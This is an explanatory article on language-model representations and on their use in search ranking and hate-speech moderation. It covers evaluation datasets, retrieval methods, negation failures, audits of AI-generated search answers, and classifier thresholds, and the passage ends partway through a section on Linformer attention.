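# Language models in search ranking, hate-speech moderation and medical coding, and the missing checks on their internal representations

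## How language models represent meaning, and the 2022 call for checks on it

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to words based on the words around them. Internally it works on lists of numbers, which hold whatever it has learned in training about the meaning of words. Google has used language models to rank web pages, Facebook to find hate speech, and medical billing firms to turn doctors' notes into codes. In *VAST* (2022), Robert Wolfe and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington objected that nobody had made a test, suited to such models, of how well the numbers inside them match what words mean to people. Their complaint was reasonable, though they worded it too strongly.

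### From a sentence to a prediction

Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use the words "So long and thanks for" as an example throughout their textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*. The model first splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. Most English words stay whole because English makes up so much of the training text, but German words are often split. Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a German title of twelve words, including three for *Trägheit* (inertia). Each token has an index number in a fixed vocabulary, and the program replaces that number with a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more. One can picture the vector as a point in space, or as an arrow from the origin to that point. A vector that stands for a word, a sentence or a document is called a representation or an embedding.

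At this stage the vector for "long" is the same whether the text is a farewell or a description of a road. The model's layers then change the vector depending on the surrounding text. Each layer is a processing step that takes in a vector for every token and puts out a new one for each. The original version of BERT, which Google released in 2018, has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each vector. So does the version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) that Wolfe and Caliskan studied.

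Inside each layer, an operation called attention mixes information between tokens. The model computes three new vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query of one token by the key of another, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score for that pair. It then scales the scores down and passes them through a function called softmax, which turns them into positive weights that add up to one. The model uses the weighted average of all the values to compute the token's new vector. After a few layers, the vector for "long" in "So long" contains information from "So" and differs from the vector for "long" in "a long road".

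Language models use contextual representations, meaning that a word's vector depends on the words around it. In an example from Schüle's *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2024), "play" gets one vector in "the children play" and another in "theatrical play". Older methods such as word2vec store a single vector per word, called a static vector, so both uses of "play" share it.

In a 12-layer model, each token has thirteen vectors, one entering the first layer and one leaving each layer, so a researcher measuring a word's representation has to choose which to use. If the model splits the word into several tokens, the researcher also has to choose how to represent the word with a single vector. Wolfe and Caliskan tried the first token's vector, the last token's vector, the average of the tokens' vectors, and the largest value at each position across them.

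After the final layer, a generative model turns the last token's vector into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, the probabilities for the token after "So long and thanks for" include 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The program picks a token, not always the most probable one, adds it to the text and repeats these steps. Once "all" has been added, "the" has a probability of 0.77.

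### Cosine similarity

The standard way to compare two representations is to take the cosine of the angle between them. Jurafsky and Martin introduce the idea with very simple vectors, which they make by counting how often one word occurs near certain others in Wikipedia. If the only counts are for "data" and "computer", in that order, then "digital" is (1683, 1670) and "information" is (3982, 3325). For two vectors a and b with two numbers each, the definition is:

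cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (√(a₁² + a₂²) × √(b₁² + b₂²))

The numerator is 1683 × 3982 + 1670 × 3325 = 12,254,456. The two arrows have lengths of about 2,371 and 5,188, and the product of the lengths is about 12.30 million. Dividing gives 0.996, the cosine of an angle of about five degrees. The arrow for "information" is more than twice as long because the word appears near both neighbours about twice as often. Dividing by the lengths removes this difference, so the result depends only on the arrows' directions.

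If we count "pie" instead of "data", the vector for "digital" becomes (5, 1670) and the vector for "cherry" becomes (442, 2). The numerator is 5,550 and the product of the lengths is about 738,000, so the cosine is about 0.008 and the vectors are almost at right angles. The method is the same for vectors with 768 numbers, but the sums are longer. Learned vectors also contain negative numbers, so their cosines can range from −1 to 1.

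The same counts show how a cosine can mislead. If we count only "data" and "computer", the vector for "cherry" is (8, 2). Its cosine with "digital" is 0.86, although "cherry" hardly ever occurs near either word, because its few occurrences are split between the two in roughly similar proportions to those of "digital". A cosine depends on which directions the vectors contain and how much each one weighs, and neither has to match what a person would call similarity of meaning.

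### Encoder models, generative models and how people adapt them

GPT-2 is a generative model whose attention runs only backwards. The program sets the score between a token and any later token to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. BERT leaves out that restriction, so each token's vector draws on the words on both sides of it. Guessing the next word would then be trivial, because the answer would already be in the input, so BERT's developers trained it to fill gaps instead. In the procedure Jurafsky and Martin describe, the training program picks 15% of the tokens at random. It blanks out 80% of those, swaps 10% for random words and leaves 10% unchanged, and the model has to assign high probability to the original tokens. In their example, "So long and thanks for all the fish" loses "long" and "thanks", and "apricot" replaces "the".

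Models like BERT are called encoder models. They produce contextual representations for another component to use, and do not normally write text. They tend to be far smaller than generative models. BERT has about 100 million trainable numbers, or weights, while the largest version of Llama 3 has 405 billion.

Engineers usually fine-tune an encoder to make decisions. They attach a small classifier to the top layer and train on labelled examples, such as posts that reviewers have marked as hateful or acceptable. For a two-way decision, the classifier can be as small as a 768-by-2 table of weights, which turns one vector into two scores. Users can instead prompt a generative model. They type an instruction, perhaps with a few worked examples, and the model continues the text. This changes no weights, and the effect disappears when the conversation ends. Worked examples with wrong answers can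 still improve the results, which suggests to Jurafsky and Martin that the examples mainly convey the task and the format.

Whether a model was fine-tuned or prompted matters to anyone who hopes to inspect it after deployment. Fine-tuning can change the encoder's weights as well as the classifier's, so a score for the public version of BERT may not apply to the version a company runs. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged but changes the context, and therefore the contextual representations.

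### Intrinsic measures and task tests

Researchers can study a model through its inputs and outputs alone, or they can examine the numbers inside it. A task test takes the first approach, counting how many of the system's answers match human labels on examples that the developers kept out of training. An intrinsic measure uses the model's representations or its raw token probabilities, without running the task the model is deployed for.

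One intrinsic measure uses SimLex-999, a list of word pairs that people have rated for similarity from 0 to 10. "Vanish" and "disappear" score 9.8, "muscle" and "bone" score 3.65, and "hole" and "agreement" score 0.3. A researcher computes the cosine for every pair and checks whether the cosines rank the pairs as people do. The usual statistic is Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when the rankings agree perfectly and around 0 when they are unrelated.

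Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2018) argue in *WiC* that a task result mixes the quality of the representations with the effects of everything else in the system, including the algorithm on top and its settings. A poor score therefore does not show which part to fix. A single public model may also end up in thousands of products, so a fault in its representations would be worth finding before anyone builds on them. On the other hand, representations affect users only through the system's output. If a search engine returns good pages on a large and realistic set of queries, an odd similarity score between two of its vectors may not matter. Whether intrinsic tests, which score the representations directly, are worth adding depends on whether they reveal failures that the task test missed, and only experiments can settle that.

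### The argument of 2022

Wolfe and Caliskan make their case in a few sentences of their introduction. Laid out in steps, it runs as follows.

1. Organisations use language models for consequential work.
2. The way to assess the semantic quality of representations is to compare their geometry with human judgements of language.
3. The comparisons that researchers have been using, such as SimLex-999, were made for static vectors and cannot capture what context does to a word.
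4. Nobody has made such a comparison for contextual representations.

Therefore no one measures the quality of what deployed models encode. The word "despite" links the models' wide use to the missing test, and implies that someone ought to measure that quality, given the stakes.

The paper supports its claim about consequential use with citations, mostly to company publications. Google's *Understanding searches better than ever before* (2019) announced that the company was using BERT in search ranking. Meta's *How AI is getting better at detecting hate speech* (2020) reported that the company was running Linformer, a more efficient design for large language models, on Facebook and Instagram posts. Salian's *Cure for the Common Code*, a post on Nvidia's blog, described a medical-coding startup that used a version of BERT. Wolfe and Caliskan also cite a survey of mental-health chatbots and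 the millions of downloads from a public library of models. These sources are good evidence that the models were in production, but they give little idea of how much any one decision depended on the model's representations.

The paper gives good reasons to doubt the older tests. A list of similarity ratings offers no clear way to build a context that agrees or clashes with a word, so it cannot separate the word's contribution from the context's. More than 90% of the words in SimLex-999 and in a similar list, WordSim-353, are single tokens for GPT-2, which leaves rarer words almost untested. Some earlier researchers reduced a word's many contextual vectors to one so that they could run the old tests, but this discards the variation between contexts that is at issue. Wolfe and Caliskan's own experiments, which compare GPT-2's vectors with human ratings of how pleasant words are, support these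 criticisms, since context and token-splitting both change the scores a great deal from layer to layer.

Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados had published a test for contextual representations four years before the 2022 call for checks, so its unsupported claim that nobody had made one is wrong as worded. Each item in their dataset, Word-in-Context, gives two sentences that share a word, such as "bed" in one sentence about a river and another about a glass of water at night. The task is to decide whether the word has the same meaning in both. A static vector can do no better than chance, because it is identical in the two sentences. The researchers took BERT's two vectors for the word and answered "same" when the cosine distance between them fell below a cut-off. The larger BERT model got 65.5% right, compared with 50% for guessing and an average of 80% for people.

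They had designed it to replace a 2012 test that also put words in context, but whose human raters agreed poorly with one another. The average correlation between one rater and the rest of the group was 0.52, lower than the 0.65 reached by Word2vec, which ignores context.

Armendariz, Purver and colleagues (2019), in *CoSimLex*, came closer still to what Wolfe and Caliskan were asking for. They wanted to capture shifts in meaning that dictionaries don't list as separate senses. In a baking recipe, butter seems closer to margarine than to olive oil, since butter and margarine are both solid. In a text about vegan cooking, margarine becomes more similar to olive oil. For their dataset, people rated the same pair of words in two passages, and a model's score depends on how well its representations predict the ratings and the change between them. The released version had 340 pairs in English,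 112 in Croatian, 111 in Slovene and 24 in Finnish. Researchers were using it well before 2022. *BRUMS at SemEval-2020 Task 3* (2020) describes one team's entry in a public competition built on the dataset, and *Evaluation of contextual embeddings on less-resourced languages* (2021) used it to examine embeddings directly.

Wolfe and Caliskan's reference list includes neither dataset. They were not the only researchers to overlook existing work or to set a high bar for what counted. Armendariz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no direct method existed, although they discuss Word-in-Context a few pages later and fault it for treating meanings as all-or-nothing. A narrower version of the 2022 claim still holds, because the 2022 test, unlike either earlier dataset, was built to separate the effects of context, token-splitting and the few directions that dominate a model's geometry.

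The paper also gives little evidence that a poor intrinsic score matters in use. Wolfe and Caliskan chose their main subject, GPT-2, partly because it had done badly on intrinsic tests "despite strong performance on downstream tasks", which counts against that idea. They attribute much of the poor result to a few very large values in the top layer that dominate the cosine similarity, so the earlier tests had underrated the model. GPT-2 is also a generative model, while BERT, the model in their search and medical-coding examples, is an encoder. Results for BERT are in an appendix, and they tested none of the deployed systems they mention.

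Wolfe and Caliskan also do not propose a rule for deployment. They say that designers and users of language models must consider worst-case outcomes, and they call measuring social bias an important step towards assessing harm. But they set no minimum score and do not say who should run the test before a model goes into service. Their conclusion recommends the test to researchers as a way to extract better representations and measure them accurately.

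### Three questions inside one complaint

The claim that "there is no test" needs different evidence depending on whether it means that no measure exists, that no measure predicts anything of practical importance, or that nobody responsible for a deployed system uses one.

The datasets of 2018 and 2019 show that such checks exist, and Word-in-Context is still in use. *WiC is Not WSD* (2026) applies it to large language models, which must output "true" or "false". This tests a model's answers, whereas applying a cut-off to the cosine similarity between its vectors tests the vectors themselves, so the same sentences can serve as a task test or as an intrinsic measure.

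Whether intrinsic measures predict behaviour is much less settled. Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026), in *RPAM*, write that no earlier intrinsic measure for generative models had shown a strong relationship with the associations in the text those models produce. They propose a new measure, based on token probabilities, that does show one. For 399 words, its scores have a correlation of 0.73 with the pleasantness ratings that one chatbot model gave when asked. However, rating single words is a very different task from ranking web pages or coding a hospital chart.

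The company publications that Wolfe and Caliskan cite describe only checks on results. Google wrote that it had tested its search changes extensively to make sure they were helpful. Meta gave the share of removed hate speech that its systems had found before users reported it, and Salian gave the reduction in human coding time. None of the three publications mentions examining the model's representations, though engineers would not normally describe such work in a company announcement.

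## Search ranking from query to result page

Of the three uses, search depends on representations most directly, because many search systems compare vectors to decide which pages a person might see. This comparison is only one step. A search system looks up candidate pages in an index, then reorders the best of them with a slower model. Increasingly, it also writes an answer above the links. Any of these steps can cause a bad result, and often only the company that runs the system can find out which one did.

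### Finding candidate pages

Most of the work happens before anyone types a query. A crawler downloads pages, and indexing software stores them in a form that is quick to search. The older form lists, for each word, the pages that contain it. BM25, the usual scoring rule for such lists, scores a page on the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. It ignores word order, so "brazil traveler to usa" and "usa traveler to brazil" get the same results.

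A newer kind of index stores a vector for each page or passage, which an encoder model computes in advance. When a query arrives, the encoder turns it into a vector q. The program then scores each stored vector d with the inner product:

s(q, d) = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ

Most of these systems scale every vector to length 1, which makes the score equal to the cosine of the angle between the query and document vectors. The program returns the documents with the highest scores. Researchers call this method dense retrieval, and they call the model a bi-encoder because it encodes the query and the document separately.

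Separate encoding keeps costs down because the engine computes each page's vector once and reuses it for every query. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, 2026) compared ten large language models with 26 embedding models on 37 tasks, including retrieval. The best language model scored 77.6 out of 100 and the best embedding model scored 77.2, but one run through the tasks cost $154 with the language model and $0.11 with the embedding model. The drawback of separate encoding is that a page's one vector has to serve every question people might ask about it.

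Many systems use both kinds of index. *Preference Is Not Position* (Bian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested one that takes up to 150 passages from dense retrieval, 100 from BM25 and 50 from a model that assigns learned weights to words. The system merges the scores with weights of 0.70 for the dense vectors and 0.15 for each of the others.

### Reordering the candidates and scoring the order

The next model is usually a cross-encoder. It reads the query and one candidate page as a single text, so attention can mix information between them. The word "not" in the page can then affect how the model processes the query, which is impossible when a model encodes the two separately. But the cross-encoder has to run once for every pair of query and page, so engineers apply it only to a shortlist. Some engineers now prompt a generative model to grade or rank the candidates instead.

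Researchers need a score for a whole list to tell whether reordering helps. Suppose the Brazil query returns five pages, and only the third and fifth deal with visas for Brazilians. A common metric, normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), gives a relevant page at position i a credit of 1/log₂(i + 1). The credits for positions 1 to 5 are 1, 0.63, 0.5, 0.43 and 0.39, so this list's total is 0.5 + 0.39 = 0.89. The best order, with the relevant pages first and second, would total 1.63, so the list's nDCG is 0.89/1.63, or about 0.54. A reranker that moved both relevant pages to the top would raise it to 1.

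A simpler metric, reciprocal rank, is one divided by the position of the first relevant page, which here gives 1/3. The second relevant page does not affect it. Researchers average it over many queries and call the result mean reciprocal rank.

Reordering search results helps on some tasks but not others. El Assadi and colleagues found that a language model raised nDCG over the first ten results from 22.3 to 35.1, on a scale of 100, on BRIGHT, a set of queries that take reasoning to match with the right document. On BEIR, a set of more ordinary search tasks, a strong embedding model scored 63.1 alone, while the best combination with a reranker scored 60.3. Good embeddings can be enough when the query and the page are obviously about the same thing.

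### What Google has disclosed

Pandu Nayak, Google's vice president of search, wrote in the company's 2019 announcement that BERT would help with one in ten English-language searches in the United States. One of his examples was the query "2019 brazil traveler to usa need a visa". Google's earlier system failed to account for the importance of "to" and returned results for US citizens going to Brazil, while the version with BERT returned a page for Brazilians. Nayak also described a failure, in which BERT's best guess for "what state is south of Nebraska" was a community called South Nebraska. The announcement gives no error rates, so these examples don't show how often BERT succeeded or failed.

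By October 2020 Google was using BERT on almost every English query, according to *Google: BERT now used on almost every English query* (Search Engine Land, 2020). Google's *How AI powers great search results* explains that BERT ranks documents and that Google also used BERT training to improve older systems that retrieve them. The same post describes hundreds of algorithms running together, including RankBrain, which dates from 2015 and relates words to concepts, and neural matching, which has compared whole queries with whole pages since 2018. Google has published little about how far BERT moves any particular page in the results, which can't be inferred from how often BERT runs.

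The US District Court for the District of Columbia set the remedies for Google's search monopoly in the US government's antitrust case. Its *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) describes a Google ranking model called RankEmbed and a later version, RankEmbedBERT. Google trains them on a portion of 70 days of search logs and on scores that human raters give to results. RankEmbed can find good documents even when the query lacks some of their terms. It needed a hundredth of the training data of earlier ranking models and gave better results.

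PPC Land, a trade publication, describes RankEmbed as a dual encoder that compares queries and documents by inner product, which is the dense retrieval described above. It also mentions DeepRank, an earlier ranking model based on BERT, but does not explain how it works. PPC Land writes that RankEmbed can do poorly on rare queries, but the US District Court for the District of Columbia, relying on Nayak's testimony, found it particularly helpful for them. The sworn evidence deserves more weight, although both claims could be true, because a model can greatly improve results for rare queries and still do worse on them than on common ones.

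The opinion also describes two systems that draw on user behaviour. Navboost is in effect a table of which results people clicked for which queries, built from 13 months of data. Glue extends it to the other features on the page, such as maps and images. The court ordered Google to share the user data behind Glue and RankEmbed with qualified competitors, but not the models. Outsiders therefore still cannot run Google's encoder on two sentences to see how close together it puts them.

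In these systems, a bad representation would probably do most harm on queries nobody has typed before. If thousands of people have typed a query, their clicks can correct a poor vector, but a new query has no past clicks on that exact query to help. Google reported in 2019 that 15% of daily searches were new. It has not published the effect of each part on rare queries, so the claim about harm is an inference from how the parts work.

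### Passages that differ by a negation

One of Nayak's 2019 examples was a query about parking on a hill with no curb. Google's older systems had ignored the "no" and returned advice for hills with a curb. *NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) tested whether retrieval models in general can handle negation, using 2,556 pairs of passages that are almost identical except for a negation. In one pair, both passages describe how steel replaced nickel in coins, but one excludes the United States and Canada and the other includes them. For each passage, crowd workers wrote a query that the other passage does not answer. A model gets credit for a pair only if it ranks the right passage first for both queries, so random ordering scores 25%.

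No bi-encoder scored above 12%, which is far below chance. This follows from the scoring formula. If the two passages have vectors d₁ and d₂, the gap between their scores for a query q is the inner product of q with d₁ − d₂. A model gets the pair right only if this gap is positive for one query and negative for the other. Weller and colleagues found that the two passages' vectors were nearly identical. The two queries also usually differ by only a few words, so the gap tends to have the same sign for both. The model then ranks the same passage first for both queries and gets no credit for the pair.

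This failure does come from the representation. The correct ranking depends on a detail that the passage's vector barely records, and the inner product uses only the query and passage vectors.

*Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test, added models that had appeared since, and found that newer models do better. The table gives the best score for each way of comparing a query with a passage.

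| Method | Best in Weller and colleagues | Best in van den Elsen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Bi-encoder, one vector per text | 11.1% | 39.0% |
| One vector per token | 19.7% | 19.8% |
| Cross-encoder | 50.6% | 65.2% |
| Generative model that orders the passages | – | 77.3% |

The second row barely changes because the later study tested no new models of that type. The 77.3% is from OpenAI's o3-mini, which is now an old model, so it is not an upper limit for generative models. People find the task easy, and three annotators each ordered ten pairs without a mistake.

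Training can put more information about negation into a single vector. After fine-tuning on NevIR's training pairs, one bi-encoder got 50.1% of the test pairs right, but its general ranking got worse. Its mean reciprocal rank on MS MARCO, a collection of real search queries, fell to 0.06, and it began to rank pages about the wrong famous people above exact matches for a name. Van den Elsen and colleagues chose the version with the best average on both tests, which scored 48.9% on NevIR and 0.20 on MS MARCO. The bi-encoder's improvement did not carry over to ExcluIR, a dataset of queries that exclude something, such as a request for Dutch flowers other than tulips. Of the four types of model they fine-tuned, only the cross-encoder improved on both kinds of negation after training on one.

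Users see a whole list of results, not a pair of passages, so Bian and colleagues put the NevIR passages back among other candidates. Their merged retrieval scores ordered only 10.8% of pairs correctly. For 96% of the queries, though, retrieval found the right subject and placed both passages in the top 20, so a reranker could still correct their order. A cross-encoder reranking the top 20 results raised the share of correctly ordered pairs to 43.4%, and Qwen3-14B, a generative model that graded each passage from 0 to 4, raised it to 59.0%.

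With Qwen as the reranker, 61% of the remaining errors came from tied grades. Qwen gave the two passages the same grade, usually the highest, for 27% of queries, and the program then kept them in the order set by the weak retrieval vectors.

The same experiment shows that a narrow test, such as the negation score, can hide a large loss in ranking quality. A ranker trained only to choose between paired passages preferred the right one for 56.6% of queries, compared with 52.3% for the merged scores, but it also pushed the right passage from an average position of 4 down to 92.

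Negation errors have also appeared on real result pages. Weller and colleagues reproduce a screenshot of a Google result for a question about what to do after a seizure. The result listed holding the person down and putting something in their mouth, both of which the source, a University of Utah Health page, had said not to do. They attribute the error to a failure to catch the negation. Google had found a suitable page, however, and the harm came from how its software extracted a passage. We cannot tell from the screenshot whether the fault lay in a vector, the model that chose the snippet or a rule for splitting up pages.

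### Combinations that one vector cannot express

Weller also led a study of a more general limit. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many numbers a vector needs if a search engine is to be able to return any possible set of results. Take n documents and suppose that each query should return k of them. For every set of k documents, there must be some query that scores everything in the set at least 2γ higher than everything outside it. The margin γ leaves room for noise. If all vectors have length 1, the number of dimensions d must satisfy:

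d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

Here C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents. Two different sets need two different queries, and because of the margin, their query vectors lie at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the query vectors therefore don't overlap. They all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ, whose volume is (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ times that of a small one, so there can be at most (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ queries and at most that many result sets.

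With γ at 0.1 and a million documents, the bound is 12 dimensions for sets of two, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. Vectors for web-scale search usually have fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest in research have about 4,096. The bound is mathematically sound, but how much it matters in practice depends on what people search for, because it assumes that every set must be reachable and nobody will ever want most of them. Queries that join conditions with "and", "or" and "not" make unusual combinations more likely, and AI agents that search on a user's behalf write many such queries.

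The researchers built a test called LIMIT to see whether real models have this problem. It has 50,000 short profiles of invented people and 1,000 queries of the form "who likes X?", each with two right answers. The answers all come from the same 46 people, and the queries cover almost every possible pair of them. Leading embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the right profiles into their top 100 results, while BM25 was close to perfect. On a version with only the 46 profiles, the best embedding model put fewer than 60% of the right answers in its top two. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every query correctly when given all 46 profiles in its prompt.

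The small version of the task shows that the theorem does not explain this failure. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly, without a language model, 12 dimensions were enough for all 46 profiles. The models they tested have between 1,024 and 4,096. Another method solves the task from the same text, so the fault is in the representations, but it comes from how the models turn text into vectors, not from a shortage of dimensions. Fine-tuning on similar queries from a separate training set did not fix the problem, raising the share of right answers in the top ten from almost nothing to only 2.8%.

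BM25's success also depended on queries and profiles sharing words. When the researchers replaced the items in the small version's profiles with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by 89% and a leading embedding model's fell by 39%. This is a good reason to run both kinds of index, as the system in the negation experiment does.

### Relevance labels that models make

Every score described so far depends on labels marking which pages are relevant, and ranking models are often trained on such labels too. Human labels are expensive. Labeling for a single task at TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, takes six expert assessors several weeks of full-time work. Researchers have therefore begun using language models to produce labels for both commercial search results and research collections.

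Mohtadi and Demartini (2026), in *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis*, looked for patterns in where models and people disagree. They used about 20,600 human judgements on 97 queries from TREC's 2019 and 2020 collections, and labels from four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. A separate encoder turned each query and its document into one joint vector, and a clustering program grouped nearby vectors. They then measured agreement within each group, using a statistic that stays stable when one label dominates, because between 73% and 85% of the documents were irrelevant.

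The disagreements came up most often in queries that ask for a definition, concern policy or can be read in more than one way. On these queries the models either missed relevant documents or accepted irrelevant ones. Earlier studies that Mohtadi and Demartini review found that models tend to rate relevance too highly, especially when a passage repeats words from the query. GPT-4's leniency inflated the scores of search systems but left their order fairly stable, so labels from lenient models may be safer for comparing two systems than for deciding whether one is good enough.

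These errors arise in the labelling step. The study finds them using vectors from a different encoder, which serve as a map of subjects and provide no information about the representations inside the four judges. Some of the disagreement may not be model error, since people also differ over what an ambiguous query means. The judges are models from 2024, and current ones may have other weaknesses. Still, a retrieval model trained on such labels would learn their mistakes, and the way to fix the resulting fault in its vectors would be to improve the labels.

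### The generated answer

For some queries, Google now places a written answer, called an AI Overview, on the results page. The general method, retrieval-augmented generation, is to run a search, put text from the retrieved pages into a generative model's prompt, and have the model write an answer with links. The US District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google supplies its Gemini models with web results through a system called FastSearch, which uses RankEmbed's signals. FastSearch retrieves fewer documents than the full search engine, so it is faster but returns lower-quality results. AI Overviews run on a branch of the Gemini family, so errors in RankEmbed could plausibly affect the written answer.

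In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) audited these answers from outside Google. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, they submitted 55,393 trending US queries from 19 Google Trends categories, each from a browser with no search history. Google showed an overview for 13.7% of them. The rate was 64.7% for queries phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest.

The researchers used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the pages its overview cited. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, at least one cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with one another about 1.4%. In about 42% of the overviews, the cited pages supported every claim. Two people checked a sample of 100 of Grok's verdicts, 20 from each category, and agreed with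 98.

The 11.0% rate is probably somewhat high, partly because the crawler did not read cited pages on social media and video sites. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also changed after Google wrote the answer and before the crawler fetched the source. Trending queries are an unusual sample, as just over half are about sport. The audit tested claims against their citations, not against the facts, so an unsupported claim may still be true.

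A second audit, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), examined 3,474 overviews for medical questions. It estimated that the cited text supported only 56.7% of the statements that could be scored, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%. Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of health claims, but their health sample had only 74 overviews, and the two studies used different queries and checking software. Xu and colleagues also accepted support from any page the overview cited, while the medical audit tested each statement against the text cited for it. The medical audit's test is closer to what readers do when they click the link beside a sentence.

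Neither audit can trace an error to a vector, but the type of error gives some indication of where it arose. One overview stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but a page it cited said that the craft would not go into lunar orbit. The system had found the right information, so the error probably arose when it wrote the overview. Claims that no cited page mentions are harder to trace. They could come from the generative model's training, from a page it used but did not cite, or from one of Google's data feeds. Xu and colleagues also found that the credibility of the sources had little to do with how well they supported the claims, so better retrieval alone would probably not fix the problem.

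## Hate-speech moderation from post to removal

A moderation system has to turn a model's output into a yes-or-no decision, so an error may remove a harmless post or leave an abusive one up, whereas an error in search ranking usually just puts a page in the wrong place in a list. People at the platform decide what counts as hateful and how high the model's score must be before the system acts, and these choices can cause as many errors as the model does.

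### From a written policy to a decision

Moderation starts with a written policy. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) defines hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group, or people for belonging to one. Protected characteristics include race, religion, disability, sex and sexual orientation. Under this definition, "I hate immigrants" is hate speech and "Death to all capitalists" is not, though a platform might remove the second under its rules on threats.

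Reviewers then label a sample of posts according to the policy. If the platform fine-tunes an encoder, the model learns the policy only from these labels, because it never reads the policy itself. One widely used training set, which Thomas Davidson and colleagues published in 2017, has 24,783 tweets labelled hateful, offensive or neither. Only 5.8% are labelled hateful. A stricter labelling rule would produce a different classifier from the same tweets. Many such datasets are small, specific to one platform and very uneven in the groups they cover, according to *PersonaHate* (2026).

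When someone publishes a post, the encoder turns it into a vector and the classifier turns the vector into a score, usually between 0 and 1. Engineers typically set two thresholds. The system removes posts that score above the higher one, sends those between the two to human reviewers and leaves the rest up. Reports from users also go to the reviewers. A user whose post is removed can appeal, and a reversed decision can become a new training label.

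Even researchers who test the same product choose different cut-offs. Perspective, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores each text for attacks on identity. Röttger and colleagues counted a text as hateful at a score of 0.5, while Chance and Chang (2026) used 0.7 in *Policy Over Purpose*. Error rates for Perspective therefore mean little without the cut-off used.

### Why most flagged posts can be harmless

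Suppose that a platform receives a million posts and 1,000 of them are hateful. Its classifier catches 90% of the hateful posts and wrongly flags only 1% of the others. It flags 900 hateful posts and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 8% of the flagged posts are hateful. If p is the share of posts that are hateful, r the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless posts that it wrongly flags, then:

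share of flagged posts that are hateful = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Here p is so small that the second term in the denominator is far larger than the first. Such a small p is realistic. In late 2020 Facebook estimated that hate speech accounted for 10 or 11 of every 10,000 content views on its platform, although a share of views is not quite the same as a share of posts.

Automatic removal in this example would delete about eleven harmless posts for every hateful one. The classifier is much more useful with human review, since reviewers would read 10,890 posts instead of a million. The platform could also raise its cut-off. If the classifier then caught 60% of hateful posts and flagged 0.1% of harmless ones, about 38% of flagged posts would be hateful, but 400 hateful posts would get through instead of 100. The right choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which can't be determined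 by measuring the model.

Test sets can hide the problem because hate speech usually makes up a far larger share of them than of a platform's posts. About 69% of the cases in HateCheck are hateful. If the same imaginary classifier were run on posts with that share of hate speech, more than 99% of the posts it flagged would be hateful. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on hateful and on harmless posts, is 94.5% at both HateCheck's share and the platform's.

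### Models that read the policy

A generative model can take the policy as input along with the post, as Google's ShieldGemma does. Software converts the probabilities that the model gives to "Yes" and "No" as the next token into a probability that the post breaks the policy. Chance and Chang, who tested ShieldGemma among other systems, counted anything above 0.5 as a violation. The system still has a score and a cut-off, but staff can change the policy by editing a paragraph instead of relabelling thousands of posts. However, a short policy leaves many cases open, and the model's training then determines how they are decided, in ways the people who wrote the policy may not have intended.

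Reclaimed slurs are one such case, since members of a group may use a slur for themselves with pride or affection. Chance and Chang used 300 posts containing one of three slurs, each labelled by at least five people from the relevant community. They tested four general-purpose models and four built for moderation, with Perspective as an older baseline. No system agreed reliably with the annotators, and all did worst on language that Black communities have reclaimed. Only the systems with a policy in the prompt responded to new instructions, and adding definitions changed their explanations more than their decisions.

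The models in that test, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old. The task was also partly unfair, because the annotators answered assuming that the author belonged to the group, which a moderation system often can't determine, however its policy is worded.

The wording of a hate-speech definition can affect which posts a model gets wrong. *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?*, from Delft University of Technology, compared definitions based on platform policies, legal frameworks and theories of hate speech. Overall performance stayed fairly stable, but the individual errors differed substantially. The models misclassified some context-dependent posts under every definition, which suggests a weakness in the models and not just an ambiguous policy.

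### Facebook's system in 2020

Wolfe and Caliskan cited a system of the older kind, built on classifiers. In its 2020 post, Facebook described two recent additions. The Reinforced Integrity Optimizer used the classifiers' results on live content to guide their training, instead of relying only on a fixed set of examples. Linformer reduced the computation needed to run a large language model on the huge number of posts the company handles.

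Linformer is a cheaper form of attention. In ordinary attention, every token's query meets every token's key, so a text of n tokens needs n² scores. Sinong Wang and colleagues at Facebook, who published the method in 2020, found that much of the resulting table of weights was redundant. Their design compresses the n keys into a smaller number, k, each of which is a learned mixture of the originals, and does the same to the values. In symbols:

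attention = softmax(Q(EK)ᵀ / √d) FV

Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and E and F are the learned compression tables. Each token now needs only k scores. With k at 128, a 512-token text needs 65,536 scores instead of 262,144. The saving grows with the length of the text, but there would be none for a 20-token comment at that setting.

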